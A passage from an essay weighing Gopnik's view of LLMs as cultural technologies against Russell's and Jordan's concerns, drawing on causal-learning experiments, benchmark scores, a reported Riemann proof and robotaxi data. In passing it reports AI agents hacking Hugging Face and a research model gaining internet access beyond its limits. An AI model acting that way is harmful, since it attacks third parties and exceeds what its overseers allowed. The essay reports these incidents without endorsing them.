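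Lederman and Mahowald answer that both the words and the way they fit together come from human text. A simple program could replace "Shakespeare" with "Barack Obama" in a sentence and produce one that was new, false and meaningful. LLMs do something far more complicated, but they too produce intelligible text only because people trained them on intelligible text.

New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person, and then give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. This is recognizably Robespierre, but probably nobody had ever called him that, so the name couldn't have got its reference from the training text.

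Perhaps the invented name got its reference from the user, who intended it to refer to someone. But Lederman and Mahowald think the name would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had produced the same prompt with no user involved. They find it more promising to say that the reader supplies the meaning, but then it is hard to explain why marks made by the wind in sand don't mean anything.

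A simpler explanation would be that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. Philosophers called interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if assuming that it has them explains its behavior well. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who gives this theory some chance of being true should become more confident that LLMs have beliefs and intentions. They don't claim to have proved the theory, and the increase in confidence could be small. Suppose you give the theory a 30 percent chance, and the example raises your confidence from 50 to 80 percent if the theory is true and makes no difference otherwise. Your overall confidence rises by 9 percentage points.

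In reply to a related point, Shalizi says that telling an LLM to be an agent only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. Likewise, GPT-4 may well have produced the name by continuing a pattern, since human writing is full of riddles and code names. But an interpretationist would answer that physics can explain a person's behavior too, and nobody concludes that the person has no intentions. When Farrell and Shalizi returned to the subject in 2026, they called it a category error to think of LLMs as self-motivated agents in the making, but they didn't address the example.

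The objection weakens the comparison with libraries more than it does Gopnik's doubts about superintelligence because, as Lederman and Mahowald point out, rabbits and spiders also have beliefs and desires.

### Models that learn from results

Cowen mainly objected that the *Science* article ignored reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. He said these models could prove theorems and make small discoveries that weren't already on the internet. Gopnik replied that people have written out the steps of many solutions, and that the models find patterns in those steps and apply them elsewhere. She said she would be impressed if the models designed experiments that revealed something new about the world. Cowen thought this was already happening in biology. Gopnik was skeptical but said they would have to wait and see.

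Her reply works for a model that has learned only from text. But engineers can also train a model by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. This makes reasoning that leads to the right answer more likely, whether or not a person ever wrote anything like it. Gopnik herself told Inner Cosmos that computers mastered chess and Go through this kind of learning. The *Science* article discusses reinforcement learning only as a way of using human ratings, so it doesn't answer this part of Cowen's objection.

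Tool use creates a similar difficulty. An LLM that can run programs may try one, read the error message, and change its approach. It is acting, perceiving and revising, though only within a computer's files. Farrell gave the best available reply in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, a post published five months after the *Science* article. He argued that LLMs rely on fixed summaries of human culture and aren't directly updated by contact with reality. Training is also so expensive that companies update their best models only at long intervals.

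This is a real difference from a child, who learns all the time. But an LLM can save notes and read them later, and a company can train its next model on records of what worked. These systems may learn from experience slowly and clumsily, but they still learn from it, unlike a library.

### Can a cultural technology be dangerous in Russell's sense?

Gopnik could still say that an LLM with tools takes its main task from someone else and so doesn't form new goals of its own. That wouldn't reassure Russell, whose argument is about machines that pursue the goals people give them. Where a machine got its knowledge doesn't matter to him either. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face presumably learned much of what they knew about hacking from human writing, but the attack was still real. An LLM may be a cultural technology when it drafts a letter and part of an agent when someone connects it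 to tools and gives it a task.

Farrell and Shalizi reply that LLMs aren't optimizers, even though engineers use optimizers to train them. They cite research by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, which found that models increasingly become "hot messes" the longer they reason, a problem that greater scale won't readily solve. If so, an AI system left to work for a long time is more likely to become incoherent than to pursue the wrong goal relentlessly.

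This is a better answer to Russell than the card catalog comparison, because people can test it. But it also weakens the claim of a category error. If LLMs, like card catalogs, could not be agents, nobody would need to measure how coherently they pursue a task. And if coherence is what matters, engineers may be able to improve it.

One of Farrell and Shalizi's own historical examples gives another reason not to feel reassured. They write that in Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated harvests, the central authorities took the crops, and more than 30 million people starved. A bureaucracy isn't a mind, and nobody had to want the famine for it to happen. The state acted on a measure that left out what mattered most, much as Russell fears a machine will.

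## What experiments and working systems show

Gopnik has spent several years testing her claim that LLMs pass on what people already know but can't discover things for themselves. In the best-known test, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik gave children, adults and five language models problems in which the usual tool was missing (*Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, 2023).

### The compass and the teapot

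Suppose you need to draw a circle and have no compass, only a ruler, a teapot and a stove. The ruler is no help, but you can trace around the base of the teapot, even though a teapot looks nothing like a compass. Yiu and colleagues counted choosing the teapot as innovation. They also asked which of the three objects goes best with a compass, and counted choosing the ruler, which people associate with compasses, as imitation.

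The human participants were 30 adults and 42 children aged three to seven. The children watched animations of the problems, while the models got the problems as text. Because the models' answers changed with the order of the options, the researchers tried all six orders and averaged the scores.

| | Imitation (%) | Innovation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4 | 85.2 |
| Adults | 84.9 | 95.7 |
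| GPT-4 | 83.3 | 75.9 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 73.1 | 58.9 |
| Claude | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8 | 45.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9 | 8.9 |

Every model did worse at innovation than at imitation, as Gopnik had predicted. Text-davinci-003 scored below the 33 percent that guessing would have given, presumably because it tended to choose the ruler.

But OpenAI released GPT-4 only about four months after text-davinci-003, and GPT-4 trailed the children by 9 points. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, a gap that small could be chance. An experiment like this can show a gap at one date, with one way of asking the question, but it can't establish a permanent limit, as the "(Yet)" at the end of the article's subtitle implies. Nobody appears to have published scores on the same task for 2026 models.

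The question Yiu and colleagues asked was also narrower than whether machines can innovate. They wanted to know what a system can learn from human text and images alone. Newer models are also trained with reinforcement learning on tasks, so a perfect score from one of them would make the answer less relevant to the systems people now use, but it wouldn't prove the answer wrong.

### Finding the blickets

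Gopnik's other main test uses a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when someone puts the right blocks, called blickets, on it. The word is invented, so nobody can solve the problem by remembering facts about blickets. Any one blicket is enough under the easier rule, but the harder rule requires two together.

Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, let 85 four- and five-year-olds play with a new detector on a screen. Some had first seen two other detectors, one following each rule, while others had seen demonstrations that left the rule unclear. On average, the children lit up the new detector within 25 seconds and then kept experimenting for about three minutes. Those who had seen both rules tried more than five of the seven possible combinations of blocks, and the others tried fewer than four.

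The children were better than chance at telling blickets from other blocks, but far from perfect. The researchers didn't ask them which rule the machine followed, because it is hard to get a meaningful answer from children that young.

Kosoy, Chan and colleagues described the same kind of evidence in words to two early LLMs, GPT-3 and PaLM, in a companion paper, *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022). When the description included an example of each rule, the models picked the right rule in five tests out of six. They did worse at naming the blickets, and GPT-3 sometimes named seven wrong blocks. Reinforcement learning agents did badly on rules held back from training, even after up to 3 million steps. The 2023 article, which also drew on later tests, summed up this line of work as showing that LLMs did not produce the correct rules from the data, but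 the 2022 results were more mixed.

Some of the models' answers cited the team's own blicket papers as their source. Once a test is on the internet, a model may produce the right answer from memory. Later researchers have tried to avoid this by changing the test's wording or rules.

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, called their blocks "nexioms". Gopnik is one of the authors. Adults and six LLMs could test any combination of four objects for as long as they liked, then had to name the two nexioms and the rule. These are the shares that got everything right:

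| | Easier rule | Harder rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| gpt-5-mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| deepseek-reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| deepseek-chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

GPT-5 beat the adults on both rules. When it solved the harder problem, it used about 10 tests, compared with 11 for the successful adults, though it spent about twice as long on each test. There were 32 possible answers, and a yes-or-no test can at best halve them on average, so even an ideal experimenter would need about five tests.

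The paper nevertheless concludes that strong models generally remain below "top human performance" on the harder rule. But the top humans were a handful of participants chosen because they got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 wasn't compared with children, which is a better reason for caution. In earlier studies, where participants watched someone else's tests, preschoolers did better than adults at the harder rule.

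The study supports Gopnik in another way. Another group of adults proposed their own tests but saw the results of somebody else's. Under the harder rule, only 12 percent of them found the right objects, compared with 45 percent of people who only watched and 69 percent of those who ran their own tests. Thinking up experiments didn't help people who couldn't see the results. A chatbot that only answers questions can't see the results of an experiment either, but an LLM connected to the detector can.

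Discovery often requires noticing that an old rule no longer works. Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved every standard blicket problem they gave it. In the new problems, the rule changed without warning after the machine had lit up three times. Sonnet solved 96 of 110. In 12 of its 14 failures, it answered right after the third success, before any sign of the change could have appeared. In the 81 problems where it did get evidence of the new rule, it was right 79 times. It did less well in a smaller test where the new rule required three objects.

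Alderete and colleagues open their paper by saying that current AI agents cannot revise their set of hypotheses. All four work at a company, Amigo AI, and were testing software meant to add this ability. Their results for the model without the software suggest that it already had a good deal of this ability.

### Pictures are harder

The models have done worse with pictures. *KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024) tests visual analogies by showing an everyday object that changes in color, size, number or orientation. The person or model identifies the kind of change, then exactly how the object changed, and then picks the picture that shows the same change in a new object. The researchers tested 42 children aged three to five and 250 adults. OpenAI's o1, the best of the four models, did worse than the children on number and on mirror images. It often identified what had changed but could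 not apply the change to a new object.

Those scores are now out of date. In *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o got all three steps right on 35 percent of 700 KiVA problems, and the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash did so on 76 percent. KiVA is public, so either model may have been trained on it. Other basic visual tasks were still hard for models at the start of 2026. *BabyVision* (2026) compared 16 adults with 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The adults solved 95 percent of the maze problems and the best model solved 30 percent. On mirrored patterns, the figures were 89 and 50 percent. OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models.

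### Exploring and discovering

*Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (Nisioti, Risi and colleagues, 2024) found that an LLM playing a crafting game explored no better than a program that combined items at random. ARC-AGI-3, a harder test of exploration, consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

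The ARC Prize Foundation reported in "ARC-AGI-3" (March 2026) that people could solve all of the games and the leading models scored under 1 percent. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026).

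These scores show that LLMs can explore an unfamiliar place and change their approach based on what they find, at least when the place is inside a computer. The difference between 70 and 100 percent also suggests that part of any low score in this field may be due to the setup rather than the model.

Gopnik told Cowen in 2025 that she would be impressed if models designed experiments that revealed something new about the world. In "TasteVal" (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested something close to this by giving Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent ran them. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models' efficiency had been doubling about every three months. At that rate, models would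 have trailed the best experts until about four months before Opus 5.5.

This meets much of Gopnik's challenge, but the experiments were on software, and the researchers chose the questions. An LLM that is good at choosing software experiments may not be as good at choosing experiments on cells or patients, where a single result can take months.

The most famous discovery came in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude and written it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). Alpöge had guided the approach until, he said, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish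 line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026).

Gopnik had told Cowen that reasoning models reuse steps people have already written out, but nobody had written out the steps of this proof. She could say that Claude combined methods it had learned from mathematicians, but human mathematicians do that too. Combining old methods counts as discovery if it can settle a question that nobody had been able to answer for 167 years.

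The proof is weaker evidence against Jordan. His 2018 forecast concerned abstract reasoning about real situations. The abstract reasoning has arrived much sooner than he suggested, but the situations he meant involve missing data and people who change their minds, and number theory has neither. Lean can check whether each step of a proof is valid, while no such checker exists for reasoning about a hospital or a city.

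None of these results shows a machine choosing its own goals, which Gopnik and her coauthors list among the things an agent must do. Riemann posed his question long before there were computers, and even in ARC-AGI-3 the designers decided what counts as winning. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) directly compares how five models and 175 people chose goals in a game about brewing potions. On each turn, the player chose one of six potions and then guessed its recipe, and nobody was paid for learning more recipes.

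The people gradually explored and learned different potions, and varied a good deal from one another. Most of the models either found one potion that worked and kept making it, or did surprisingly badly. Asking the models to reason step by step helped only a little. This supports Gopnik's view that human curiosity differs from what LLMs do. But the models did choose goals, though dull ones, and repeating a success is sensible for a system whose training rewarded success.

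### Robotaxis and software

Jordan expected automated road transport to resemble air traffic control, but so far Waymo's taxis find their own way through streets full of human drivers, with nobody coordinating all the traffic. Fortune (November 2026) reported in "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans..." that the taxis were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Improving the individual car has helped far more than Jordan's comparison suggested.

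Waymo's cars have done worse on freeways. On November 11, 2026, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then paused its driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. A controller doing for roads what air traffic controllers do for planes would have told every car that the road was closed. These failures fit Jordan's argument that good drivers still need a well-designed traffic system. But Waymo's cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, so driverless cars can be useful without a complete redesign of that system.

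Jordan has better evidence from software. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads didn't rise to match (MIT Sloan, "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?", September 2026).

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If writing code is a third of the work behind a release and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, companies can release only about 27 percent more software, because reviewing, testing and deciding what to build take as long as before. This is what Jordan means when he says whole systems matter more than single abilities. Other explanations are possible, such as bigger releases or a delay before new code reaches customers. The bottleneck also may not last, since AI companies are trying to automate reviewing and testing too.

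Russell can point to a pause at OpenAI. The company reported in "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for part of the autumn after a research model gained limited internet access.

### Results that don't fit together

The success of Opus 5.5 at choosing experiments is hard to reconcile with two other findings from 2026. *CausalGame* (2026) puts LLM agents in games where the obvious pattern is misleading. In one game, the agent sees only the drones that survived, so it can easily draw the wrong conclusion about what helps a drone survive. The scoring separates lucky designs from those based on sound causal reasoning, and none of the agents reasoned about causes reliably.

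*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (November 2026) gave agents simulated gene networks with a hidden fault and let them run any experiments they liked. The agents restored healthy behavior in networks whose faults they couldn't explain, and some had collected the evidence they needed without drawing the right conclusion from it.

Perhaps the results differ because LLMs were trained on a great deal of text about AI research and none about an invented gene network. The difference may also arise because these two studies examined how the agents reached their answers, while TasteVal measured how efficiently a model used its experiments. Melanie Mitchell, whom Russell once debated, thinks researchers still lack good methods for measuring machine cognition. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she recommends borrowing methods from research on babies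 and animals, and recalls a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language.

The horse was harmless because it failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer. The agents in the gene study, by contrast, did repair the networks. Gopnik can fairly cite them as evidence that LLMs still don't build causal theories as well as people do. But this does little to ease Russell's concern, because a machine that can change a system without understanding it may also do damage it doesn't predict.
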